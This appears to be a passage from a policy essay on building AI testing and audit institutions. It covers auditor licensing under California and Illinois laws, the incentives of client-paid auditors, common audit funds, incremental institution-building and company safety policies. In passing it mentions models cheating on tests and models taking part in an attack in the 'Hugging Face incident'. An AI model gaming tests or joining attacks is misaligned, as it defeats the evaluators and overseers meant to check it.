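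Evaluators, too, could misuse a finding of "insufficient evidence", because it is a safe answer for anyone afraid of being wrong. The laboratory should have to say what evidence was missing and what it would have settled. Its report should also separate planned tests from those it added later, which are often valuable but easier to choose selectively.

Northgate can then respond or make repairs, and the laboratory retests. A panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work considers technical disputes. Northgate and the oversight body receive the full report, as does a regulator if action is needed. The public receives a statement of the scope, result and limits.

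### Publishing, requiring changes and blocking a release

Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that different groups hold the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, with nothing connecting them. They write that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. The founder of a testing body has to decide how much more authority it should have.

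The power to publish findings is the easiest to justify. Publication lets customers, journalists and other evaluators use a finding, and makes it harder for a developer or a minister to bury it. The halt to CAISI's reports showed how much the public loses without publication. A report can leave out details that would help attackers, but a developer that expects bad publicity may still share less with the testing body. The body should have this power anyway, because otherwise its warnings reach only people who have reasons to ignore them.

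The power to require changes would have helped with GPT-5.5, where AISI found a weakness but couldn't check the final fix. But a testing body that prescribes a fix will later have to judge its own advice, and may be reluctant to admit that the advice was bad. Testers also know less about a product than the engineers who built it. The testing body could avoid most of these problems by requiring the developer to correct a serious defect and submit the corrected version for retesting, while letting the developer choose the method.

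The case for blocking a release is that some harm cannot be undone. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent it. For example, a report published the day after a dangerous model's weights appear online comes too late for anyone to recall them.

The main objection is that tests make mistakes. Suppose 2 of the 32 models released each year are dangerous, and the body's test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It would flag about five models a year, three of them safe. Developers would lobby against each of these decisions, and the body's managers would feel pressure to soften their findings.

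Even if most flags are wrong, holding every flagged model is worthwhile with these numbers if a dangerous release does more than about 1.7 times the damage of an unnecessary delay. That threshold is low for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, and a shorter delay is easier still to justify because it does less damage.

A testing body could have the power to impose a brief hold, perhaps two weeks, when a result crosses a threshold that officials set in advance. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices move past a fixed level. A separate regulator would hear from the developer and decide whether to extend the hold, so the testers would not have to weigh the developer's lost sales against the danger they had measured. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", so the hold would need rehearsal.

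### What a body with few resources must own

Legal powers and invitations are of limited use to a body that can't run a test itself. Adan and colleagues used public documents to examine twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. For each, they asked who designed the evaluation and who controlled the computing, data, funding and model access it relied on. They found that participation in evaluations had grown more readily than control over them.

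In a study led from Barcelona, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans. African co-authors received credit for collecting the images but had no documented role in the design or analysis. The whole study ran on one consumer graphics card, so a shortage of hardware doesn't explain this division of roles.

Other projects had African designers but relied on borrowed resources. IrokoBench, a set of language tests, depended on five short-term sources of computing power, and its team had to apply for each separately. Projects like this were only partly independent, because their teams could choose the questions but couldn't be sure of being able to run them again on the next model.

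Only two projects reached high independence, and in both, the African team controlled the design and the resources. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a grant to study how much recorded speech a system needs to recognise African languages. SAfriSenti, a South African project that detects sentiment in text, combined university hardware with rented computing and had no outside funding, though its reliance on volunteers limited its size.

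This pattern is partly due to the definitions, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also had few cases, and some roles may have existed without appearing in the public reports. But no project in the sample achieved more than partial independence by controlling only the design, which is a useful warning to founders whose partners offer them only a seat on the design committee.

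A small body should control its questions and scoring rules. In the international network's exercise on AI agents, the lead institutes' tools scored Kenya's fraud tasks. If a partner decides what counts as a harmful answer in Kiswahili, the local body can't correct a bad definition.

It also needs enough computing to repeat its most important tests without asking anyone. This can be cheap: Sunbird's study took about 20 hours on advanced chips, which would cost $60 at an assumed $3 an hour. Tests of AI agents cost far more, at $500 a run in the earlier example, but a body could still repeat one ten times for $5,000. It would also need at least two permanent staff who can run the tests.

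A small body can borrow the rest if its contract is good enough. Adan and colleagues want written access terms that last several years and include the right to publish separately and to keep using the shared data and tools. They also want each participant to lead at least one part of a joint exercise, including its scoring, and to get direct access to the models. A small body has some bargaining power because its knowledge of local languages and crimes is hard for a large institute to replace.

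Access to unreleased models will be the hardest to obtain. None of the five African benchmarking projects had documented access to one, so they produced their evidence after developers had decided to release the models. Until that changes, a small body can probably do the most good by testing products already in use in its own country's clinics, banks and public offices. It can ask these organisations for usage logs that a foreign developer may not have.

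## Licensing, checking and paying private auditors

A government that can't hire enough testers can let private firms examine developers, and supervise the firms instead. Connecticut, Illinois and California all passed laws on private AI auditors between May and September 2026. Illinois will require developers to hire auditors but doesn't approve the auditors itself. California will approve auditors, but hiring one will be voluntary.

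### What the state still has to do

Private firms can pay more than civil service pay scales allow and hire more staff when developers release more models. Developers can pay for the audits, which seems fair because they profit from the products that create the risk. A president can't halt a private firm's reports as easily as the White House halted CAISI's.

But licensing firms doesn't create specialists, so private auditors and state institutes will compete for many of the same people.

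A supervisor also has to decide which audit firms deserve trust, since a firm can't credibly certify itself. It has to set criteria, admit firms, inspect their work and remove the bad ones. The supervisor could be a non-profit like ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees. Kalkar and colleagues think such a body might be better protected from political changes and government pay caps than a government agency.

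Licensing criteria can't be very demanding yet, because AI testing has few proven methods. Kalkar and colleagues would start with what a supervisor can check now, such as technical expertise and written quality controls, then require validated methods as they become available. A small firm could show detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of employing a compliance department.

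A licence should cover only a defined kind of work. A firm that can judge an AI tutor in a classroom may know nothing about hacking, so its licence shouldn't let it decide whether Heron can break into a company's network. If no single firm has all the skills needed, several could apply together, with one of them responsible for the result.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the supervisor inspect a random selection of audits, along with the most consequential ones and those that have drawn credible complaints. The supervisor would accept each audit, accept it with corrections, or find it seriously deficient. An auditor whose conclusions lacked support would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense. The supervisor could also hide proficiency tests in an auditor's ordinary work to see whether the auditor is as careful when it doesn't know it is being tested.

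Serious or repeated failures would stop the auditor from taking new work, and could cost it its licence.

Kalkar and colleagues also want the supervisor not to run its own evaluations, because of the conflict of interest. This makes sense if it means the supervisor shouldn't compete with the firms it licenses. But a supervisor that never runs tests will soon be unable to tell a good test from a bad one, so it should at least rerun parts of the audits it inspects.

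### Comparing the laws

The texts of California's two laws are in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026), and the Illinois text is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the other measures in the table.

| Measure | Who is covered | Compulsory audit? | Who recognises auditors | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Firms that want IVO status | No | Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
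| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with state law | No, but auditors must register | Government Operations Agency, by registration only | 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yes, every year | Nobody | 1 January 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Companies that volunteer their AI systems | No | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five bodies | Pilot under a law of May 2026 |
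| Ohio HB 628 | Firms that want an IVO licence | No | State attorney general | Bill of December 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Developers of frontier models | Yes, every six months | CAISI | Draft of June 2026 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Very large frontier developers | Yes, every six months | Commerce Department | Bill of July 2026 |

Virginia has gone no further than asking a state commission to study whether IVOs would be useful.

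### California approves and registers

SB 813 tells the Government Operations Agency to write the rules for becoming an IVO. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, employs enough experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or revoking its status for reasons such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. Each IVO will report yearly on its methods and on changes in its funding.

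The law's 2028 deadline applies only to the agency's criteria and procedures, so the first IVO may be approved later. Kalkar and colleagues, however, say that IVOs must receive their status by 2028. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also describes that year as the deadline for certifying them.

No developer has to hire an IVO, and the legal benefit of hiring one shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. In an early version, a developer that was sued over an injury could have used certification as a defence to liability. The legislature then reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it.

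This will probably reduce demand for IVOs. But a generous legal shield would have made a false clean report more valuable, and the state has no experience yet in telling good auditors from bad ones. Connecticut went a little further by letting companies that pass verification obtain what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This stronger reward is less risky because the pilot is small. Connecticut may approve only five bodies, and a research institute must evaluate the pilot and make recommendations, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026).

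The register created by AB 1405 is closer to a directory than a licensing scheme. From 2029, auditors must register before selling or carrying out a covered audit in California. To register, an auditor submits its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and a description of its procedures and the standards it uses. The law requires auditors to assign competent people, but the agency doesn't have to test anyone's competence before registering an auditor. The register must state that California doesn't endorse the auditors listed.

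The rules on independence are more demanding. An auditor can't have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, and it can't audit a control it designed. A firm that writes Northgate's biology tests, for example, couldn't later audit them. An auditor also can't assign someone to a Northgate audit if that person worked for Northgate on the same subject in the previous 12 months.

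The law is weaker on auditors who go to work for the companies they audit. An earlier version barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version forbids seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor could sign a report on Friday and start discussing a job with Northgate on Monday.

Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of the law's rules on reports and independence, and California's accountancy board will investigate complaints about them. That makes it easier for accounting firms to enter the market. But the board will need help from AI specialists if a complaint concerns a badly designed hacking test rather than a conflict of interest.

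AB 1405 lets the agency investigate reports of misconduct and protects an auditor's employees who make them. The agency can remove a firm after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. But the law doesn't require routine inspections, and a lenient audit may produce no complaint because the client is pleased with it.

Even a register can be expensive to run. The agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of the scheme, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If 25 auditors split costs of that size equally, each would pay $200,000 to $400,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a small specialist probably couldn't. California could cover part of the costs from general taxation if it wants small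 firms to survive.

### Illinois compels

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement covers any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that first meets these criteria after 2028 has 90 days before the requirement takes effect for it.

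If Northgate qualifies, it must publish and follow a framework that describes how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain, among other things, which test results would count as dangerous, how Northgate protects Heron's weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using Heron internally.

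An auditor checks every year whether Northgate has complied. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of what Northgate has published, though Northgate can make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. In the report, the auditor must state whether Northgate substantially complied, describe any material departures, assess Northgate's internal controls, and explain the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

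Within 30 days of receiving the report, Northgate must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing those secrets or details. This is better than the first trial at OpenAI, where the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what the company had redacted.

Even so, the state may never see the full report. Northgate sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If they ask for access, the law again gives it to them "with redactions". A supervisor would find it hard to judge an audit from a redacted copy, because the deleted passages may contain the evidence for the auditor's conclusion.

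Northgate also writes most of the standard it has to meet. Its framework has to cover ten subjects, but the law doesn't set a maximum number of dangerous answers from Heron. If Northgate sets a lax threshold and keeps to it, it will pass the audit. But it has to publish its framework, so outsiders can at least criticise the threshold.

Illinois also lets Northgate choose its auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, but no agency decides whether an auditor qualifies. A large consultancy could perhaps meet this requirement by hiring one well-known researcher.

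The law also bars a company from auditing another if either has a financial interest in the other. That clearly covers owning shares, but it's less clear that it covers running a business together, as Anthropic and Accenture do. AB 1405's wider wording about business relationships more plausibly would.

Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company with revenue of $20 billion, $3 million is 0.015% of revenue, whereas the EU's limit is 3%. Such a company will probably worry more about the publicity from a bad audit than about the fine.

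A developer could eventually show that its Illinois auditor is competent by choosing one that California has approved as an IVO. But Illinois's audits begin on 1 January 2028, which is also the deadline for California's criteria, so for at least the first round, developers will probably have to choose auditors that neither state has vetted.

### The federal proposals and the White House accord

Both federal proposals would require developers to hire auditors and have a federal body license those auditors, combining two measures that Illinois and California have separated. They would also require two audits a year instead of one, which suits the pace of new releases but doubles the number of auditors needed. Both proposals cover only catastrophic risks.

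The Great American AI Act would override some state laws. Under the Illinois law, the state can let developers comply with federal rules instead if Congress passes rules that are at least as strict and include independent audits.

The draft would also protect licensed auditors from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct. An auditor earning a few million dollars a year couldn't survive a claim for a billion-dollar disaster, and without some protection careful firms may stay away. But immunity this broad would cover gross carelessness as well as honest mistakes. The threat of losing the licence would then be the main deterrent against carelessness, so the licensing body would need real inspectors. A cap on damages would protect honest auditors while leaving the courts some role.

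On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. No court can enforce it. The auditor clause may get companies used to auditors, and a company that has publicly promised to hire one may find it awkward to refuse. But Kalkar and colleagues think the accord endorses the present system, in which developers choose and pay their own evaluators, and that it could make independent verification less meaningful.

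### What goes wrong when the client pays

An auditor that depends on its client for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient this year. Credit ratings are the best-known example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities, and if one agency wouldn't give a security the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to another. Investors relied on the grades, and when the American housing market collapsed, many top-rated securities lost their value. We can't tell from the crisis how much of the rating error came from banks paying the agencies, because the crisis had other causes and some agencies may have believed their own bad models. But government recognition and the need to protect their reputations weren't enough to keep the agencies' ratings accurate.

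Illinois forbids payments that depend on the audit's result, and California forbids them for IVOs. Northgate therefore can't offer a bonus for a clean report, but it can hire a different firm next year if it dislikes the report.

Suppose the auditor makes $600,000 a year in profit from Northgate and would normally keep the contract for another five years. A critical report raises the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points. Being honest then has an expected cost of:

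0.4 × 5 × $600,000 = $1.2 million

Now suppose that a supervisor re-checks 10% of audits, always notices a false clean report, and imposes a penalty that costs the auditor $5 million. The expected cost of being lenient is 10% of $5 million, or $500,000. That is less than the $1.2 million the auditor gains by being lenient, so leniency is still the better choice for the auditor. To change that, the supervisor would have to re-check more than 24% of audits or raise the penalty above $12 million.

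Many auditors would report honestly anyway, out of professional pride or fear for their reputation. But developers with something to hide are the most likely to shop around, and they need to find only one firm willing to overlook problems.

An auditor can depend on a developer for things other than fees. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office. That equals the cost of one employee for a year in the earlier worked example. METR also relied on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Its report was unflattering to OpenAI, so there is no sign that the free access made METR lenient. But an evaluator that needs free access can't easily continue its work if the developer withdraws it. A public fund could pay for the computing instead.

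Selling advice creates a similar problem. After accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred American auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit, because those services could be more lucrative than the audit. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. An auditor should still be able to recommend improvements in its report, as Illinois requires, as long as it isn't paid to carry them out.

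### Paying auditors from a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers keep paying for audits but no longer choose the auditors. A law would require each developer to pay a fee in advance, scaled to how much evaluation its models need. A fund administrator would collect the money, then select, assign and pay the auditors. The licensing body would decide which firms qualify but wouldn't award contracts, and neither developers nor auditors would have any part in running the fund. A publicly accountable body would approve the fees and budget, and an independent party would audit the fund every year.

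The money would go into five accounts:

- Evaluations, matched to the expertise each one needs.
- A protected reserve for repeating tests, investigating incidents and retesting after repairs. Neither the developers nor the original auditor could veto this work.
- Shared methods, training and grants for new firms.
- Public reports on findings across the industry.
- Administration, including appeals and reviews of auditors' performance.

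The reserve may be the most valuable of these. A second opinion usually costs extra at a time when the people who commissioned the first one would rather not hear it. If the money is already in a protected account, they can't use the expense as a reason to refuse.

In the earlier calculation, the fund would remove the $1.2 million cost of honesty as long as a critical report didn't affect the auditor's next assignment. The auditor could still make money by doing less work. If skipping some tests saved $300,000, a 10% chance of losing $5 million would be enough to deter the auditor, provided the re-check revealed the missing work. The fund therefore still requires inspections, but fewer of them.

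Kalkar and colleagues cite several existing schemes as models, but each supports only part of the proposal. Public companies pay compulsory fees to the US accounting oversight board, which shows that the law can make an industry fund its own supervision. But those fees fund only the board, and the companies still choose and pay their auditors. American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products since 1992, but they can't choose their reviewer because one public agency makes the decision.

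The closest match comes from British financial regulation. The Financial Conduct Authority can order a firm to pay for a review by an independent "skilled person". In some cases the authority appoints the reviewer, so the firm pays but doesn't choose who reviews it. The authority orders these reviews when it sees a need, whereas the AI fund would pay for them routinely.

Voluntary funds are less reassuring. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the first six years of its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove content. Meta can't take that money back, and the trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts. But the board relies on Meta for more money, so its future depends on whether the company still wants it when the trust runs low. An AI audit fund that relied on developers' goodwill would have the same weakness.

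### With few developers and few auditors

A fund like this would be easiest to run with hundreds of companies and dozens of competent auditors, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers and perhaps even fewer firms that could audit them properly.

Suppose there are eight developers and three qualified auditors. Even if an administrator assigns auditors at random, Northgate, one of the developers, will soon know all three. If one auditor has a business relationship with Northgate and another has just hired Northgate's former head of safety, conflict rules leave only one possible auditor. Staff at all three firms may also share much of the developers' outlook, which no payment scheme can change.

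A small number of auditors also makes it hard to remove a bad one. If three firms share the eight audits and the supervisor removes one firm, the other two have to do four each, half as many again as before, and their work may suffer. Supervisors will be tempted to overlook failures, so they need milder penalties that they would actually use, such as making the firm repeat the audit at its own expense or barring the individual who led it. Illinois's requirement for a lead auditor's signature would make it easier to identify that person.

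The size of the market will affect who enters it. If each audit costs $3 million, the eight audits are worth $24 million a year, or $8 million for each of the three firms. A global consultancy could probably earn more by advising developers, so a ban on doing both may drive it out of auditing. The remaining firms would be specialists that relied on the fund for almost all their income. They would no longer fear the developers but might fear the fund's administrator. A government that could choose the administrator could reward auditors for finding what it wanted. Random assignment reduces this risk too, because it prevents the administrator from handing out audits as rewards. Fixed terms for the administrator would also help.

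But a small market makes inspection much easier, because a supervisor could re-check all eight audits each year. Suppose each audit takes eight people ten weeks, or 80 person-weeks, and a re-check takes a quarter of that. The eight re-checks would take 160 person-weeks, or a year's work for four people, and would cost $1.6 million a year at the $400,000 a head used earlier. With every audit re-checked, a penalty of just over $1.2 million would make leniency unprofitable in the earlier calculation, even if developers still chose and paid their auditors.

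A state could therefore start with compulsory re-checks while it worked out the details of a fund. The supervisor would need the unredacted report and the auditor's working papers, but neither Illinois nor California gives a supervisor routine access to both. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for ten years, so a later law would only have to give inspectors access to them.

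The fund still looks worth setting up. A re-check can catch an auditor who ignored evidence in the file, but it may miss one who avoided asking for evidence. With the re-checks included, the eight developers would pay an average of $3.2 million each, about 0.6% of revenue for a company just over Illinois's $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for a larger one.

### Finding enough auditors in time

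MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that delaying compulsory audits until 2028 gives firms about a year and a half to build their expertise. On the assumptions above, eight audits a year would take 640 person-weeks, the work of 16 people. If all eight developers had their audits in the same ten weeks, the auditors would need 64 people at once. The federal proposals would double the year-round need from 16 people to 32.

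These numbers are large for a field in which METR could send only six people to its embedded assessment at Anthropic, though they would be small in accounting or consulting. Illinois could spread the work by giving each developer a different month for its audit. Auditors could also borrow some of their staff from other industries, because checking a committee's minutes takes less knowledge of AI than checking whether a hacking test was any good.

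Illinois's audit clause makes no exception for a developer that can't find a qualified auditor, so developers won't be able to wait for a good firm if there are too few. The easiest solution for everyone would be to interpret "demonstrated competence" generously. Weak firms would then gain experience, clients and a record of completed audits, which would make it harder for a later licensing body to turn them away.

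Illinois could avoid some of this by publishing its own interpretation of competence before 2028, drawing on California's draft criteria if they are ready. It could also encourage teams that combine an accounting firm, which can examine records and controls, with a laboratory that can test models. For the first year or two, a report listing the parts of a developer's framework that the auditor lacked the skills to check would be more useful than a confident opinion on the whole framework.

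## Building by small steps

Letting auditors admit what they can't yet check is a cautious way to begin. Some founders would apply the same caution to the whole institution, starting with a limited body and extending it as experience shows what works. The main arguments for this small-steps strategy, and most of the evidence, come from research on public administration and on governments in poor countries.

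### Why small changes can be safer

The political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, imagined an official who has to deal with inflation. The official could rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then compare every possible policy, including abolishing markets or abolishing all public controls. Lindblom called this the "root" method and thought nobody knew enough to carry it out. In his alternative, the "branch" method, the official picks a simple goal, such as stable prices, and compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one.

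This takes much less knowledge. An official choosing between two juvenile court procedures needs to know only how they differ and what followed from similar differences in the past, not everything that leads young people into crime. A founder can likewise decide whether to test AI in a second hospital without a complete theory of AI risk.

In the article's section *Succession of Comparisons (5b)*, Lindblom gives four reasons why a series of small changes avoids serious lasting mistakes. Earlier steps teach officials what similar steps are likely to do. Officials never have to predict the results of a big jump. Each new step tests the prediction behind the last one, and officials can often correct an error fairly quickly because the next decision comes soon. This last reason assumes that the error can be corrected, so it doesn't apply to irreversible failures.

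The method also relies on staff remembering the earlier steps. Travelwest's summary, *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, points out that officials who lived through those steps know things that outsiders don't, so each side may find the other's reasoning odd. High staff turnover is therefore especially damaging to a body that builds by small steps.

### One cycle in an invented testing unit

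Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, in *Escaping Capability Traps Through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation*, turned this approach into a method for governments that struggle to carry out their policies. Officials start from a problem that local people have identified, experiment, get feedback quickly and adapt. They also involve many people, because a reform needs support as well as a good design.

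Suppose a health ministry sets up an AI testing unit with six staff. A hospital uses Heron, a fictional Northgate model, to summarise patient records, and its doctors complain that the summaries leave out drug allergies. The unit chooses to work on this problem because the doctors already care about it and the hospital can supply the records.

Two engineers and a pharmacist on loan take 200 records that mention an allergy and compare them with Heron's summaries. Heron left the allergy out of 14 summaries, or 7%. Before writing a report, they show the results to ward staff, and a nurse notices that most of the bad summaries come from records with scanned letters. The unit sorts the records into scanned and typed, and finds that Heron missed the allergy in 12 of the 100 scanned records and 2 of the 100 typed ones.

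The hospital then has a clerk type in the allergies from scanned letters. When the unit tests 100 new records of this kind, Heron misses three. The change has probably helped, but the true miss rate could still be from about 1% to 8%, so doctors should keep checking the originals.

Two more hospitals ask for the test, and the ministry's purchasing office agrees to require it before buying similar products. The unit now has a working method and several groups that would object if a minister closed it, but it still knows nothing about whether Heron could help someone make a pathogen.

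In their later book *Building State Capability* (2017), Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock compare driving from St Louis to Los Angeles in 2015 with trying to reach the west coast from St Louis in 1804. The driver can follow a map, but the explorer has to find the route along the way. Much of AI testing resembles the 1804 journey, although a new body can use some of what AISI and METR have already worked out.

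### Copying an agency's form without its function

A government in a hurry may instead copy the outward form of a successful agency. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, call this "isomorphic mimicry" when the copied form hides that the organisation doesn't do its job. They cite a 1996 survey of rural schools in several Indian states, which found that 48% of the teachers on the payroll were absent, leaving many pupils with nobody to teach them.

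The imitation can last for years because funders reward it. A visiting minister can see an organisation chart, a new building and a strategy document in an afternoon, but finding out whether the staff can run a sound test takes much longer. Pritchett and colleagues describe a "capability trap" in which this activity hides the lack of progress.

An AI institute could easily have a director, a website and a seat at international meetings without employing anyone who can tell whether a model is cheating on a test. An institute can also keep its form after losing some of its function, as CAISSI did when it stopped publishing its research.

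Copying is sometimes sensible, though. Pritchett and colleagues accept that some problems have the same technical solution everywhere, and give low-cost vaccines as an example. AISI's free Inspect software is probably another such solution, so a new institute has little reason to write its own. But the institute can't copy the working relationships that make British ministers listen to AISI. A funder could check for mimicry by asking the institute to name a decision that one of its findings changed in the past year, and then asking whoever made the decision to confirm it.

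### Giving a young body too much work

The second danger is "premature load bearing", which means giving a new organisation too many tasks, or tasks that are too hard. The organisation fails, and people stop trusting it before it has had time to learn.

The health ministry's unit shows how quickly this can happen. Six people working 40 weeks a year have 240 person-weeks. If they spend half of that time on methods, they can run two full evaluations a year at 60 person-weeks each. If parliament ordered the unit to test all 32 frontier releases after its success with allergies, the staff would have less than four person-weeks for each. They would probably rerun the developers' own tests and report finding nothing alarming. If one of the models later caused harm, the hospitals might reasonably doubt the allergy test too.

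Andrews and colleagues show a similar limit in tax collection, where customs revenue stopped rising once official tariff rates passed a threshold. Officials can set a higher rate without being able to collect it. High tariffs also discourage imports, so weak collection may be only part of the explanation.

The unit could protect itself by publishing how many evaluations it can do and asking parliament to choose which ones. Politicians would then have to decide publicly to leave 30 releases untested, which they may dislike, but they would know how much testing to expect. An institution also becomes more capable partly by doing harder work, so the unit shouldn't refuse every request that stretches its capacity. Three evaluations next year would be a reasonable test of that capacity.

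### How good is the evidence?

Lindblom argues mainly by reasoning about how much officials can know, while the evidence for the later method comes largely from case studies. Andrews and colleagues report that people have used approaches like theirs in difficult places such as Afghanistan, Sierra Leone and Tajikistan, and governments have tried the method on public finances in Mozambique. These cases show that officials can work this way under pressure, but not that the method caused any improvement, because nobody knows how the same offices would have done without it. Offices that volunteer for an experiment may also have unusually energetic managers.

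Some of the strongest evidence in this research is that the usual approach fails. Pritchett and colleagues estimate that Haiti or Liberia would take millennia to reach Singapore's level of administrative capability. That is a good reason to look for a new method, but it doesn't show that this one works better. To get causal evidence, researchers would need to choose some of a group of similar offices at random to use the method, then compare results on a measure everyone had agreed on in advance. Andrews and colleagues say their method isn't a "silver bullet".

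Small successes can also stay small. Pritchett and colleagues admire Grameen Bank, which lends to poor people in Bangladesh, but note that it hasn't fundamentally changed the country's financial system. A commentary by the Accountability Initiative, a research group, argues that the method would conflict with how India makes policy. Junior officials would need more say in decisions, and they would need different incentives before they could risk trial and error.

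An AI institute would face that problem too. A tester who reports that last month's method was wrong is doing what the strategy requires, but a minister who has just quoted the result may not recognize that.

### The Dutch audits

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the Dutch government's spending and performance, built its AI audits in stages. In January 2021 it published *Understanding Algorithms*, which included a framework for auditing the algorithms that government bodies use. The framework covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, computer security and ethics. The court tried it on a small number of algorithms before using it more widely.

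In May 2022 the court applied the framework to nine algorithms and published the results in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government*. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including bias, data leaks, unauthorised access and poor control over an algorithm's performance. The nine weren't a random sample, so we can't conclude that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms had such faults. But the court found specific weaknesses that the responsible agencies could fix.

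Its auditors improved faster than the agencies they audited. Their later, broader study, *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), counted 433 AI systems at 70 organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only about 5% appeared in the public register of algorithms.

The case supports starting small, because the court could correct its framework before much depended on it. But at nine audits a year, the court would need 48 years to examine 433 systems once, so it can only have a wide effect if agencies use the public framework to check themselves and the court inspects a selection. The court also had advantages that a new AI institute lacks, including an established reputation and a legal right to government records. Some of the nine algorithms were simple sets of rules, which are much easier to audit than a frontier model.

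### Karnofsky's case for early release

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, applied similar reasoning to frontier AI. Nuclear power regulators can estimate the chance of a few well-defined accidents. Nobody can do this yet for a future AI system that might help someone build a biological weapon, since there are no past cases to count. Karnofsky thinks that mature methods could take decades to develop and that clear evidence may arrive only once dangerous systems exist.

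He therefore wants companies to treat risk management as they treat their products, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. His main examples are "if-then commitments", in which a company promises certain safeguards if its model reaches a certain level of ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this kind and described them as early versions. He thinks critics should worry less about whether these policies are rigorous and more about how often companies revise them and whether the companies answer the questions the policies leave open.

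Karnofsky recognised that governments can't easily revise laws, because every change means another political fight, perhaps under a different majority. Even giving an agency the power to write rules is hard to undo. He suggested laws that require broad practices, such as outside audits, but let companies work out the details, which is close to what Illinois later did. He also suggested institutes that could hire good people and would start with limited powers, which could grow or shrink with their credibility.

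That second suggestion suits a founder who works in small steps, but an institute that is easy to revise is also easy to weaken. The halt to CAISI's public assessments shows that a body can lose powers even for reasons unrelated to its credibility.

Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His argument favours flexible company policies over detailed early regulation, an approach those companies have reason to like. The argument could still be right, but his interest gives readers more reason to check it against the later history of the policies.

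### What happened to the companies' policies

The companies kept revising their policies. Google DeepMind updated its framework twice in 2025, and its *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* added harmful manipulation to the dangers it covers. In August 2026, Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI would revise its policy too. OpenAI's existing policy was already affecting its decisions. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that on 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk and said that only a small group of testers would have access to its full hacking abilities. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that an imperfect early policy can be useful.

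Anthropic's revisions are more troubling. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, but the size of that lead doesn't measure how dangerous its models are. The new policy does require risk reports, which gave METR something specific to criticise.

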